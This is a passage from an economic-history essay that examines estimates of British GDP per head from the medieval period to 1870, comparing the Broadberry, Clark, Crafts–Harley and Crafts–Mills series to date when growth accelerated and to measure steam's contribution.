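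The last step is to divide GDP by population. Demographers have reconstructed the English population from 1541 onward using parish records of births, marriages and deaths. Estimates for earlier dates use the number of tenants on a sample of manors. The change from England to Great Britain in 1700 also required assuming that farming in Wales and Scotland followed the English trend, and that the Welsh population stayed in a fixed ratio to the English one until the first census in 1801. A growth rate for a period that spans 1700 covers only England before that year and all of Great Britain afterward.

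### How Crafts and Harley lowered the growth rate

Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published pioneering estimates of British output in 1962 and found that growth accelerated sharply in the early nineteenth century. For that period, they divided incomes in current money by a price index to estimate the change in real output. Crafts (2019) explains in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* that the index was unsuitable and made their estimate of output growth much too high.

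Any error in the price index causes an error in estimated growth. Suppose total money income stays the same for thirty years while prices fall by 20%. Real output has then risen by 25%, or about 0.75% a year. If the index wrongly shows prices falling by 40%, output appears to have risen by 67%, or 1.7% a year. Crafts noticed in 1985 that Deane and Cole's method gave an implausibly high growth rate for commerce. He assumed instead that commerce grew in line with national income, which is slightly circular, because commerce is part of national income. Broadberry and his co-authors later replaced this assumption with figures for transport, finance and trade.

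The other error was in an index of industrial production that the German economist Walther Hoffmann published in 1955. Hoffmann had data for trades that made up only 56% of industry, and he scaled up all their weights until they came to 100%. This nearly doubled the influence of cotton and iron, which grew far faster than the rest. Harley in 1982 and Crafts in 1985 found the mistake independently. They proposed leaving cotton and iron at their true weights and scaling up only the other trades.

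In the example below, the 56% is Hoffmann's and the other numbers are invented.

| | True share of industry | Growth, % a year | Weight after scaling up everything | Weight after scaling up only the slower trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton and iron | 14% | 6 | 25% | 14% |
| Other trades with data | 42% | 1 | 75% | 86% |
| Trades without data | 44% | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| **All industry** | **100%** | **1.7** | **2.25** | **1.7** |

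Over fifty years, growth of 1.7% a year multiplies output by 2.3, and growth of 2.25% multiplies it by 3.0. The correction is exactly right here only because the trades without data grew at the same rate as the slower trades with data. If the trades without data had grown at 2% a year, true growth would have been 2.1%, and Hoffmann's method would have come closer. The revision therefore depends on a judgement, rather than a measurement, that cotton and iron were exceptional. That judgement is reasonable for industry around 1800, since most workers outside those trades still used old methods.

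Crafts and Harley restated their estimates in 1992, and the 2015 series broadly confirms them, though it shows slightly slower growth in the first three decades of the nineteenth century. Crafts calculates that revisions since Deane and Cole have lowered estimated labour productivity growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year for 1760–1800 and by a full percentage point for 1801–1830. Estimated TFP growth in the later period has fallen from 1.3% a year to 0.19%. Better estimates of working hours account for some of this, but most of it comes from lower estimates of output growth. The revisions also raised estimates of eighteenth-century income, because historians know the level of income in the middle of the nineteenth century fairly well, and slower growth up to that point means a higher starting level.

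### Clark's estimates from wages and rents

Gregory Clark estimates output from incomes, adding together wages, land rents and the returns to capital. *The macroeconomic aggregates for England, 1209-2008* gives the results by decade, and Clark lists the very high medieval figures as a puzzle. In *Before the Dawn*, Clark and McComb (2021) defend those figures and argue that England stayed Malthusian, with no upward trend in living standards, until about 1800.

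The main reason for the disagreement is that medieval records give wages by the day. Output per head is related to the day wage as follows:

output per head = (day wage × days worked per worker × workers per head of population) / labour's share of income.

Day wages, adjusted for prices, were as high as in 1800 in about half the decades between 1200 and 1800. Clark assumes that men always worked 300 days a year, so his estimates of income largely follow the day wage. If men in 1400 worked 165 days, as some evidence suggests, they would have earned 45% less a year at the same day wage. Changes in labour's share of income and in the price of food relative to other goods can also make wages and output grow at different rates, but the length of the working year matters most.

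The two sides have argued mainly about farming. Clark, in *Growth or stagnation?* (2018), objected that Broadberry's estimates imply that farm output grew fourfold between 1270 and 1870. He argued that this was impossible, among other reasons because the smaller medieval harvests would not have kept all the farm workers busy, even though employers paid extra for harvest labour. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Clark’s Malthus delusion*, replied that Clark had assigned every male farm worker to grain, when livestock made up between 42% and 64% of the value of farm output. After they divided the workers in the same proportions, each grain worker had about thirty days of harvest work even in the slackest years, much the same as in Clark's figures for 1770–1861. But this division undercounts the men available for the harvest, because shepherds could also help with it.

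Their argument about land is stronger. Clark's estimate of medieval output requires at least 18 million acres of arable land in 1290, while the official returns for 1871 show 13.83 million. Broadberry and colleagues worked backwards from 1871. They subtracted 3.2 million acres that farmers had gained since 1290 by draining marshes, clearing woods and ploughing up light soils, and added back 2.1 million lost to pasture, towns and parks. This gives 12.73 million acres for 1290, almost exactly their original estimate. Several of these adjustments are rough, but on Clark's figure more than 8 million acres would have gone out of cultivation by the 1690s, and historians have found no evidence of so large a loss.

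Clark's figures are also doubtful for the eighteenth century, the period that matters most for the Industrial Revolution. Clark and Broadberry estimate similar growth in farm output from 1300 to 1700, at 0.11% and 0.13% a year, but for the eighteenth century Clark estimates 0.04% and Broadberry 0.70%. The population grew by about 70% over the century, so on Clark's figures farm output per person fell by almost two-fifths. England did not yet import much food, so people would have had to eat far less in 1800 than in 1700, which is hard to believe.

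### Evidence from food and bones

Clark and McComb have better evidence on how many days men worked in the Middle Ages. Employers sometimes paid a man less if they fed him. If a carpenter earned 4 pence without food or 2.5 pence with it, a day's food was worth 1.5 pence, or 38% of his full wage. A man who worked only 100 days a year would have had to live on each day's pay for 3.65 days, so a day's food could not have cost him more than 27% of it. Clark and McComb found that food averaged 41% of the day wage between 1350 and 1602, almost the same as the 40% in 1834, when men worked at least 300 days a year.

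This is strong evidence against a working year of 100 days. It is weaker evidence against one of 165 days, for which the limit is 45%, although a man near that limit would have had little left for rent or a family. The test also assumes that a man lived only on his wages. If he had a few acres of his own, he could have worked that land and eaten from it on other days, and the test would then show only how long he worked for wages.

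Clark and McComb also count tradesmen. Exeter had 28 sellers of meat and fish and 13 bakers in 1377, compared with 171 and 110 in 1850. The higher ratio in 1377 suggests that medieval townspeople ate more meat. Nitrogen in medieval bones also suggests this, and skeletons show no lasting gain in height between 1100 and 1800. These findings make it unlikely that most people in the fifteenth century were desperately poor. They are less useful for choosing between the two series, however, because Broadberry's figures also imply a diet rich in meat and dairy produce, with livestock providing over half the value of farm output after the Black Death. GDP also includes ships, cloth and soldiers, and the two series could differ greatly on those even if their estimates for food were the same.

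### The length of the working year

Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, avoided the problem of day wages by collecting 6,800 yearly payments to men in England between 1260 and 1850. These workers usually received food and lodging as well as cash, so Humphries and Weisdorf added the cost of Allen's "respectable" basket of goods, which included 2,500 calories a day, clothing, fuel and rent. They then divided yearly pay by Clark's day wages to find how many days a labourer would need to work to earn the same amount.

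The implied number of days worked per year rises from under 150 in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. Just after the Black Death, it was only two or three days a week. Direct evidence is scarce but roughly agrees. One estimate is 165 days for some medieval workers, and the historian Hans-Joachim Voth used court records to estimate up to 330 days around 1800. The yearly incomes also follow Broadberry's output per head much more closely than day wages do, which is valuable support because the two series come from almost entirely different records.

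But the medieval part of the income series depends heavily on the basket. If C is a man's yearly cash wage and B is the cost of the basket, his real income is

(C + B)/B = 1 + C/B,

because Humphries and Weisdorf use the same basket to value his keep and to adjust for prices. Before the Black Death, cash made up less than 20% of pay, so more than four-fifths of the estimated income is the assumed basket. Any improvement in what employers actually provided is missing. Between about 1400 and 1550 cash was nearly half of pay. If the food and lodging in those years were worth half as much again as the basket, true income would be about 25% higher, and an estimated working year of 120 days would become 150. That would bring the estimate closer to Clark's view but still leave it far short of 300 days.

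Humphries and Weisdorf checked the basket against cases in which employers paid for board in cash or grain, and found it usually close or slightly too low. They also considered whether day labourers earned more per year than men with secure jobs, which would again mean a longer working year. Allowing for a 25% difference after the plague raises their estimate only to 130 or 140 days.

Broadberry is probably right that yearly output per head rose before 1800, but part of the rise came from people working longer hours, not from better technology. Crafts points out that if working hours rose as fast as Voth estimated, labour productivity fell between 1760 and 1800. He uses a different series for hours, which avoids that result, but warns that none of the available series is very reliable.

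### The weakest parts of the series

The medieval estimates are the least reliable. Demesnes, the land that lords farmed themselves, covered at most 25–30% of farmland. The estimates use lords' yields for peasants' land too, although studies of two Cambridgeshire manors suggest that peasants did better. The sample has 60 to 70 manors a year in the early fourteenth century and far fewer in the fifteenth, after many lords had leased out their land. Before 1490, the output of all metals is estimated from tin alone.

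Estimates of peasants' animals are weaker still. In the 2010 working paper, Broadberry and colleagues assumed that peasants kept as many pigs per acre as lords did, and said that even doubling the figure would produce an implausible jump in the records later on. The 2024 account of the method has four times as many. Such large changes show how much the researchers' assumptions can vary, though they lowered estimated annual growth in output per head between 1270 and 1700 only from 0.20% to 0.18%.

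Medieval population is uncertain too. Broadberry puts the peak at 4.81 million in 1348, while Clark's *The long march of history* (2007) finds that farm wages are consistent with a peak of nearly 6 million around 1300. If total output were the same, a population of 6 million would make output per person 20% lower. But a larger population would also have needed more food, so raising the population estimate requires raising the estimate of farm output.

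Even people who accept the series disagree about what it shows. Goldstone (2021), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, reads the new British and Dutch figures as showing a few short bursts of growth followed by long stagnation, with no sustained strong growth before 1750 and perhaps none before 1800. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, who built the series, still trust its yearly movements enough to study recessions with them. Their *British business cycles, 1270-1870* (2025) finds that farming drove most of the ups and downs until about 1730, and that recessions tended to become milder from about 1670.

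The economic historian Charles Feinstein suggested grading such figures by their likely margin of error, from under 5% for firm figures, through 5–15% for good ones, to more than 25% for conjectures. Broadberry lists such grades for the Dutch, Chinese and Japanese series, but not for the British one. The grades are judgements, and errors in different sectors may partly cancel out.

An error in the estimate for a single date distorts growth rates, while an error of the same percentage throughout the series does not. Suppose that output per head grew by a steady 0.6% a year from 1750 to 1850, and that the estimate for 1800 is 10% too low. Growth would appear to double, from 0.4% a year before 1800 to 0.8% after. The book's rates for those half-centuries are 0.44% and 0.74%. Nobody has shown that the 1800 figure is that far off, and the 1801 census makes at least the population figure fairly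 secure. But an error in the middle of Feinstein's range for good figures would be enough to create or hide an acceleration of that size.

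## When British growth accelerated

In Broadberry's estimates, output per head grew slowly through most of the classic Industrial Revolution and did not clearly speed up until around 1830. The table gives the estimated growth rates, in percent a year, for each half-century since the Black Death.

| Period | Output per head | Total output | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1350s–1400s | 0.76 | −0.30 | −1.06 |
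| 1400s–1450s | 0.15 | −0.06 | −0.21 |
| 1450s–1500s | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 1500s–1550s | −0.14 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| 1550s–1600s | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 1600s–1650s | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 1650s–1700 | 0.82 | 0.78 | −0.04 |
| 1700–1750s | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| 1750s–1800s | 0.44 | 1.21 | 0.77 |
| 1800s–1850s | 0.74 | 2.08 | 1.34 |
| 1850s–1870 | 0.58 | 2.12 (0.12 in the original) | 1.54 |

The original figure of 0.12% in the last row is almost certainly a misprint, because output per head cannot grow by 0.58% a year if total output grows by 0.12% and population by 1.54%. A figure of 2.12% makes the row add up. It also fits Broadberry's average of 1.31% a year for 1700–1870. Given the other rows, that average requires growth of about 2% after the 1850s.

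The growth rate of output per head rose from each half-century to the next between 1700 and the 1850s, but it started very low. Broadberry points out that even the early nineteenth-century rate of 0.74% was slightly below those England reached after the Black Death and after the Civil War of the 1640s. In the second half of the eighteenth century, when Arkwright and Watt took out their patents, output per head grew little more than half as fast as it had a hundred years earlier.

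### How the choice of dates moves the acceleration

Growth was much slower in the first thirty years of the half-century from the 1800s to the 1850s than in the last twenty. Broadberry's growth accounts, which split the years at the 1830s, show growth of 0.34% a year from the 1690s until then and 1.11% afterwards. Combining these figures with the half-century rates gives a rough rate for the start of the nineteenth century. Ignoring compounding, 0.34% a year over 140 years comes to about 48%. The half-century rates account for 37 points of this by the 1800s, which leaves 11 points for the next thirty years, or slightly under 0.4% a year. Growth between the 1830s and the 1850s then has to be about 1.3% a year for the half-century to average 0.74%.

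British output per head grew no faster between 1800 and 1830 than between 1750 and 1800, but after 1830 it grew more than three times as fast. Averaging growth over half-centuries makes this acceleration look gradual.

Broadberry's figures support at least four dates for the acceleration, depending on which periods one compares.

| Periods compared | Growth before, % a year | Growth after, % a year | Apparent date |
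|---|---|---|---|
| 1086–1700 and 1700–1870 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 1700 |
| 1700–1750s and 1750s–1800s | 0.19 | 0.44 | 1750s |
| 1750s–1800s and 1800s–1850s | 0.44 | 0.74 | 1800s |
| 1690s–1830s and 1830s–1860s | 0.34 | 1.11 | 1830s |

The last comparison has by far the largest increase in percentage points, which is a good reason to date the acceleration to the 1830s. But the first has the largest ratio of new growth rate to old, 3.7 against 3.3, so anyone who measures revolutions by that ratio would date the acceleration to 1700.

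Moving an end date by a few years can matter too. In the half-century figures, growth more than doubles in the 1750s. Broadberry also gives figures for output per worker, which use 1759 instead of an average for the 1750s. In these, growth hardly changes, from 0.38% a year between 1700 and 1759 to 0.44% between 1759 and 1801. The number of workers grew at almost the same rate as the population, so the difference comes from total output, which grew by 0.69% a year up to 1759 but by only 0.49% up to the 1750s, presumably because 1759 was a good year.

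### Crafts and Mills's trend breaks

A statistical model can use every year of the series and so depends less on a few end dates. Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted one to the Broadberry series, which they extended from 1870 to 1913 with Feinstein's figures for the United Kingdom. Writing y for output per head, they described its logarithm by a line that bends at a few dates:

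ln y = a + b t + d₁ (t − 1663)⁺ + d₂ (t − 1707)⁺ + d₃ (t − 1822)⁺ + u.

Here t is the year, and (t − 1663)⁺ is the number of years since 1663, or zero before then. Two further terms, left out here, let the line jump between 1348 and 1352 because of the Black Death. The coefficient b is the growth rate before 1663, which is 0.03% a year. Each d is the change in the growth rate at one bend, and the three changes are +0.82, −0.57 and +0.76 percentage points. The growth rate in each period is b plus all the changes up to that point.

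The last term, u, is the gap between actual output and the trend. Crafts and Mills's coefficients imply that less than a fifth of a shock remains after five years. In this model, a bad harvest or a war has no lasting effect, and growth changes permanently only when the slope of the trend changes.

| Period | Output per head, % a year | Industrial output per head, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1663 | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.06) | 0.15 (0.09 to 0.21) |
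| 1663–1707 | 0.84 (0.68 to 1.00) | 0.63 (0.51 to 0.75) |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27 (0.21 to 0.33) | 0.63 (0.51 to 0.75) |
| After 1822 | 1.03 (0.97 to 1.09) | 1.62 (1.44 to 1.80) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The Black Death raised output per head by 36% without changing its growth rate, although Crafts and Mills assumed that the rate was unchanged, and the data are only just consistent with this. Growth in output per head then accelerated in 1663, slowed in 1707 and accelerated again in 1822. Growth in industrial output per head did not slow in 1707, but it also accelerated sharply after 1822.

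The model's single abrupt change also reproduces the gentle rise in the half-century figures. If growth was 0.27% a year until 1822 and 1.03% afterwards, the average for 1800–1850 is 0.70%, close to Broadberry's 0.74%. No individual year in the model grows at that intermediate rate.

Crafts and Mills chose the break dates by eye, starting from the description of growth in the 2015 book, and then tried neighbouring years to see whether the fit improved. They worked this way because the automatic methods for finding several breaks were not yet reliable for series in which one year's deviation carries over into the next. They call models built this way "descriptive devices". But the confidence intervals are calculated as if the dates were known and the output figures were exact, so they are too narrow.

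If the estimate of output per head around 1822 is 10% too low and the estimates for 1707 and 1913 are correct, growth was really about 0.36% a year from 1707 to 1822 and about 0.91% a year after 1822. The first of these rates is already outside the published range. The acceleration would be smaller but still large, so an error of this kind makes its size uncertain but casts little doubt on whether it happened.

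Crafts and Mills also used the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which needs no break dates. It fits a smooth curve to the data, with a penalty for changes in slope. On this curve, growth in output per head fluctuates around zero until the late seventeenth century, is about 0.3% a year in the eighteenth, and peaks at about 1.25% in the mid-nineteenth. The standard errors are around 0.8 percentage points, so no difference between two periods is statistically significant by the usual tests.

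Growth on the smooth curve is more than one standard error above zero in only three periods: 1347–1352, 1662–1688, and from 1830 onwards. This is a weak test, but it doesn't rely on picking dates by eye, and the starts of the last two periods agree well with the bend at 1663 and fairly well with the one at 1822. Crafts and Mills prefer the straight segments, which give much smaller margins of error. The margins are smaller largely because this method assumes that the trend is straight between the bends.

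Greasley, Madsen and Wohar obtained quite different dates in 2013. Crafts and Mills report that the 2013 study fitted exactly two breaks to a series running from 1270 to 2011 and found accelerations in 1582 and 1853. Two breaks cannot represent an acceleration, a slowdown and another acceleration. The series also includes the twentieth century, when growth in British output per head reached 2.4% a year between 1950 and 1973, and this may have made the second date later. Crafts and Mills add that the dates were a side issue in the study, which gave no growth rates for the three periods separated by the breaks. I would not put much weight on either date, but the results show how much the dates can change with the number of breaks and the length of the series.

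Neither study finds any acceleration in output per head between 1707 and 1822. This agrees with Crafts and Harley, who concluded in 1992 from older figures that the new technology strongly affected growth per head only in the second quarter of the nineteenth century.

### The late seventeenth century

The acceleration of 1663 is a problem for the counting rule because trade, rather than new technology, may explain it. Output per head had barely been growing, but then grew by 0.84% a year for 44 years, a total rise of about 45%. Crafts and Mills connect this with the "commercial revolution", in which overseas trade expanded and London became the largest city in Europe. Economists use the term Smithian growth, after Adam Smith, for growth that comes from wider markets and more specialised work and does not need new machines.

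The counting rule sets no minimum duration, so the episode can't be excluded for lasting only 44 years. Growth also did not return to its old rate after 1707, but stayed at 0.27% a year for more than a century. If the lasting change is the rise from 0.03% to 0.27%, growth rose about ninefold in the seventeenth century and about fourfold in 1822, so the commercial revolution was the larger of the two by this measure.

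The ninefold figure is close to meaningless because the earlier growth rate could be anything between 0.00% and 0.06%, so the ratio could be anything from 4.5 upwards. Hanson's ratio for hunting and farming has the same weakness. In percentage points, the acceleration in 1822 was larger than the one in the seventeenth century, with a lasting gain of 0.76 points compared with 0.24.

A better reason to discount the late seventeenth-century episode is that the population was not growing. After the Black Death, output per head rose only because the population fell faster than output did. Broadberry groups the two episodes together, because the population also fell slightly in the late seventeenth century, and contrasts both with modern growth.

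The two episodes are less alike than this grouping implies. Total output shrank by 0.30% a year in the half-century after the Black Death, but grew by 0.78% a year between the 1650s and 1700. The population fell by only 0.04% a year in the later period, so land per person barely rose. In Broadberry's growth accounts for the 1640s to the 1690s, land adds 0.01 percentage points a year to growth in output per head and TFP adds 0.49. TFP grew faster then than in any of his other periods before 1870, including the 1830s to the 1860s, when it grew by 0.36% a year. The seventeenth-century rise therefore looks like a real gain in productivity, which a stable population made easier to keep but did not produce.

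This conclusion depends on the Broadberry series, which Crafts and Mills took as given. They note that in Clark's income-based figures, output per head starts growing slowly around 1600, and there is no long period of Smithian growth before 1800.

### What an observer could have seen in 1830

Modern estimates suggest that output per head grew by slightly under 0.4% a year between 1800 and 1830. This was about the same as in the previous fifty years, and less than half the rate of the late seventeenth century. Using only the estimates up to 1830, someone who identified technological revolutions by accelerations in output per head would find one in the 1660s but none for cotton or steam.

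Even if trend growth did speed up in 1822, the change would have been too recent to see in 1830, when output per head would have been only about 6% above its old path. In Crafts and Mills's model, the unexplained part of a typical year's movement is about 5.5% in either direction, so a couple of good harvests could have produced the same gap. The gap would have grown to about 15% by 1840 and about 24% by 1850. The 5.5% is an average over more than six centuries, and fluctuations had become milder by the nineteenth, so a careful observer might have noticed the change in the late 1830s, still about seventy years after the invention of the spinning jenny.

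A smooth curve would not have helped an observer in 1830 much, because the estimate is worst at the end of the series. The Hodrick–Prescott filter uses data from both sides of each year, and its errors grow quickly towards the ends. Crafts and Mills left the years before 1300 and after 1900 off their charts of trend growth for this reason.

An observer in 1900 would easily have seen that British growth had accelerated, but would have dated the acceleration to the 1820s or 1830s, the decades of the early railways. Attributing each acceleration to the technology spreading at the time would therefore make the British revolution a revolution in railways. It would leave out steam engines and cotton machinery, or include them only by allowing for a long lag between invention and growth.

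Figures for industry alone would have been a much better guide. *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2011) finds that industrial output accelerated from about 1740 to 1840, with the fastest growth in metals and then in textiles. Growth in services picked up from about 1780. The change also appears in Broadberry's estimates of output per worker, shown here as growth in percent a year.

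| Period | Agriculture | Industry | Services | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1522–1700 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 1700–1759 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1759–1801 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 1801–1851 | 0.10 | 1.23 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Growth in output per worker nearly doubled in industry after 1759 and more than doubled again after 1801, but in agriculture it slowed in both periods. Agriculture still accounted for 31% of the value of output in 1801, so the second slowdown alone reduced growth in the whole economy by about 0.1 percentage points. A national average can therefore hide a large change in one sector for decades, especially if another large sector slows down at the same time.

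The timing of the farming slowdown is uncertain. Crafts and Harley put it in the third quarter of the eighteenth century, but Broadberry and colleagues find it mainly in the first quarter of the nineteenth. Their revision raises estimated growth in the earlier period and lowers it in the later one. The acceleration in output per head now looks so late partly because historians have revised their estimates of farm output.

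### Total output and population

Defenders of the counting rule can reply that output per head is the wrong measure. Total output growth rose much earlier, from 0.49% a year in the first half of the eighteenth century to 1.21% in the second half and 2.08% in the first half of the nineteenth. Crafts and Mills fitted straight segments to total output and put the break at the end of 1781. Trend growth was 0.60% a year from 1477 to 1781 (0.56 to 0.64) and 2.04% afterwards (2.00 to 2.08). For industrial output, it was 0.67% from 1447 to 1781 and 2.66% afterwards. These dates also came from inspecting the series, but the 1781 break falls in the middle of the classic Industrial Revolution and matches Ashton's view that the pace quickened after 1782.

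The margins on these rates depend on details of the model. The working-paper version, Crafts and Mills (2016), gave a range of 2.56 to 2.76% for industrial growth after 1781, twice as wide as the 2.61 to 2.71% in the later version. Its model for industry had no terms for the Black Death. The conclusion is the same in both versions, because the increase from 0.67% to 2.66% is far larger than either margin.

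The reply is consistent, because the counting rule uses total output for the world and it would be odd to switch to output per head for Britain. But annual growth in Britain's total output was 1.59 percentage points higher in the first half of the nineteenth century than in the first half of the eighteenth, and faster population growth accounts for 1.04 of those points, or about two-thirds. Population can grow for reasons unrelated to machines.

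The economist Simon Kuznets supplied the best answer to this. He regarded a growing population together with rising output per head as the mark of modern economic growth. In a Malthusian economy the two pull against each other. If land again has a weight of 0.2, population growth of 1.34% a year takes 0.27 points off growth in output per head. Adding this back for each period gives the growth that a constant population would have enjoyed:

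| Period | Actual growth per head, % a year | With constant population, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1350s–1400s | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 1650s–1700 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 1700–1750s | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 1750s–1800s | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 1800s–1850s | 0.74 | 1.01 |

This adjustment moves the first half of the nineteenth century from third to first in growth among the five periods. The second half of the eighteenth century still grew more slowly than the late seventeenth. The population argument therefore supports the case for fast growth much better in the last part of the classic Industrial Revolution than in the earlier decades, when Arkwright and Watt were working.

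Output per head had also risen alongside population before the eighteenth century. Between the 1550s and the 1600s, English output per head grew by 0.19% a year, the same rate as in the first half of the eighteenth century, while the population grew by 0.62% a year. But output per head fell again in the next half-century. After 1700 it rose in every half-century while population growth increased from 0.30% to 1.34% a year, which had not happened in England before.

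Another problem with total output is that its acceleration partly faded. Crafts and Mills found that a curved trend fits the years after 1781 better than a straight one. On the curve, growth in total output peaks at 2.27% a year in 1857, and growth in industrial output peaks at 2.99% in 1842. They describe the Industrial Revolution as a temporary period of very fast industrial growth. For output per head, a curve did not fit any better than a straight line, so the growth of 1.03% a year looks more durable. Total output therefore has the better date but the less lasting acceleration, and the counting rule requires a lasting one.

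In 1994 Greasley and Oxley proposed identifying the Industrial Revolution by whether shocks to industrial output had lasting effects, instead of by the growth rate. They argued that between 1780 and 1851 each shock shifted the level of output permanently, whereas at other times output returned to its trend. Crafts and Mills find some support for this in the new figures when they assume a straight trend, but the pattern disappears when they assume a curved one. They conclude that fast growth was the distinctive feature of the period. I find this convincing, because under Greasley and Oxley's test, whether there was an industrial revolution depends on the shape of the trend line.

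The late date arguably does not matter if the rule is used only to divide up the distant past. From the spinning jenny to the 1830s is about seventy years, less than 1% of the time since people began to farm. Hanson's two models differ by 117 years on when industry came to dominate the world economy, so a seventy-year delay is within the error for his purposes. The delay does matter to people who want to know whether a technological revolution is happening in their own lifetime, since most of those who built the first British cotton mills were dead before output per head accelerated.

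### Fewer years of shrinking

Average growth can rise even if an economy never grows any faster in its good years. If output per head rises in a share p of all years, average growth is approximately

g = p × g₊ − (1 − p) × g₋,

where g₊ is the average rise in the years of growth and g₋ is the average fall in the others. Take an invented country that grows by 4% in 55 years of a century and shrinks by 4% in the other 45. Its average growth is 0.4% a year. In the next century it grows by 3% in 65 years and shrinks by 2.5% in 35, and its average growth is about 1.1%. The good years have become worse, but growth has more than doubled.

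Broadberry and John Wallis argued in 2017 that Britain's economy improved over the long run mainly because it shrank less often and less severely. Broadberry therefore describes the Industrial Revolution more as a matter of avoiding decline than of growing faster. After 1700, output per head grew slowly but more and more steadily, falling in fewer years and by less.

Comparisons with other countries support this. Before the Black Death, output per head in England was about $800 a year in 1990 prices, well below that of Italy and Spain. Italy also became richer after the plague, but lost the gain when its population recovered, while Britain and the Netherlands kept theirs. Each new period of growth in those two countries therefore started from a higher level. By the middle of the nineteenth century, both had reached around $3,000 and were much richer than Italy or Spain. In his survey of the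 gap between Europe and Asia, Broadberry concludes that the leading European region overtook the leading Chinese one in the eighteenth century, but he attributes this to a reduction in economic shrinking that had begun in the fourteenth.

The yearly estimates are less reliable than the comparison of levels. If each year's output estimate can be wrong by 3% in either direction, that error alone adds swings of about 4% to annual growth rates. Records improved greatly between the manorial accounts and the nineteenth century, so the number of years of apparent decline would have fallen even if the economy had become no steadier. Ten-year averages remove much of this error, and the comparison with Italy and Spain uses them.

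Crafts and Mills see their results as support for the idea that Britain had become resilient, because output per head returned to its trend after shocks. But they find the same thing in every period they study, including 1270 to 1348, when the trend was almost flat. A quick return to trend therefore cannot by itself explain why growth was better after 1700 than before the Black Death.

Less shrinking is also a poor explanation for the rough tripling of average growth within a few decades around 1830, because shrinking declined gradually over several centuries. It fits the eighteenth century better, when Britain kept modest gains that other countries had tended to lose. Less shrinking raises average growth without any new technology, so a historian who finds a higher trend still has to determine how much of it came from better years rather than fewer bad ones.

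## Why growth came decades after the inventions

A new technology can transform one industry for decades before it does much for national growth, simply because the industry starts out small. As in Hanson's sum of growth modes, national growth is an average weighted by size, so each sector adds

contribution to growth = sector's share of output × sector's growth rate.

A sector that produces 3% of output and grows by 10% a year adds 0.3 percentage points to national growth. If it keeps growing by 10% while the rest of the economy grows by 0.5%, its share of output rises every year, and so does the amount it adds to growth. The table shows this hypothetical economy over forty years, first with steady prices and then with the new sector's price falling by 6% a year relative to everything else.

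| Year | Sector's share, steady prices | National growth, % a year | Sector's share, falling price | National growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 0.8 | 3.0% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 7.1% | 1.2 | 3.9% | 0.9 |
| 20 | 15.8% | 2.0 | 5.2% | 1.0 |
| 30 | 31.7% | 3.5 | 6.8% | 1.1 |
| 40 | 53.4% | 5.6 | 8.8% | 1.3 |

In both cases national growth accelerates smoothly, although the new sector never grows any faster. The continued spread of the original invention is enough to cause this acceleration. A historian who looked for a trend break in the steady-price case would probably find one, even though no new invention caused it.

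A falling price makes the acceleration much slower, because it holds down the sector's share of the value of output. This is the more realistic case for Britain. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) notes that cotton textiles and other exports were quickly getting cheaper, and cites a 44% fall in export prices relative to import prices between 1801 and 1840. Textiles, metals and machine-making, the trades most people associate with the Industrial Revolution, still provided only 13.4% of jobs in 1851.

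Cotton spinning fits this arithmetic well, since the new machines spread quickly but the industry was small at first. Steam also started small, and for sixty years after Watt's patent it was too expensive for most users.

### Steam's measured contribution

Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker. A general-purpose technology is one that has uses across the economy, improves over time and prompts further innovations. Economists usually put steam, electricity and computing at the top of the list. Crafts counted two effects:

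steam's contribution = s × growth of steam power per worker + φ × TFP growth in supplying steam power.

Here s is the share of national income earned by steam equipment, and φ is the value of steam power relative to GDP. The first term is capital deepening, the gain from giving each worker more equipment. The second is the gain from supplying power more cheaply.

Railways show why a technology's share of GDP matters. Between 1830 and 1850, railway capital per worker grew by 22.8% a year, but railway profits were only 0.6% of GDP, so capital deepening in railways added 0.14 percentage points a year to growth. Between 1870 and 1910, profits were 2.7% of GDP, but railway capital per worker grew by 0.4% a year, so the contribution was 0.01 points a year. A technology therefore contributes most to growth in the middle of its life, when it is already large and still growing fast.

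For the second term, Crafts calculated the saving from cheaper steam power. In 1900 prices, a steam horsepower cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. Industry had about 9.66 million steam horsepower in 1910, so the saving was £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Over forty years, that added 0.05 percentage points a year to growth.

The table gives the results in percentage points a year. The working-paper version, Crafts (2003), covered only stationary engines and railways, and the published article added steamships. The steamship column here is the difference between the two versions' totals.

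| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam added almost nothing to growth before 1830, and its contribution peaked about a century after Watt's patent of 1769. But this delay explains only part of Britain's acceleration. In Crafts's 2019 growth accounts, output per hour worked grew by 0.29% a year from 1800 to 1830 and by 1.11% from 1830 to 1856, a rise of 0.82 points. Steam's contribution rose by 0.18 points at about the same time, just over a fifth of the increase in productivity growth. Steam also came too late to explain a trend break in 1822, because the first major railway opened in 1830. Crafts likewise calls any account of nineteenth-century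 growth that relies mainly on steam "surely misconceived".

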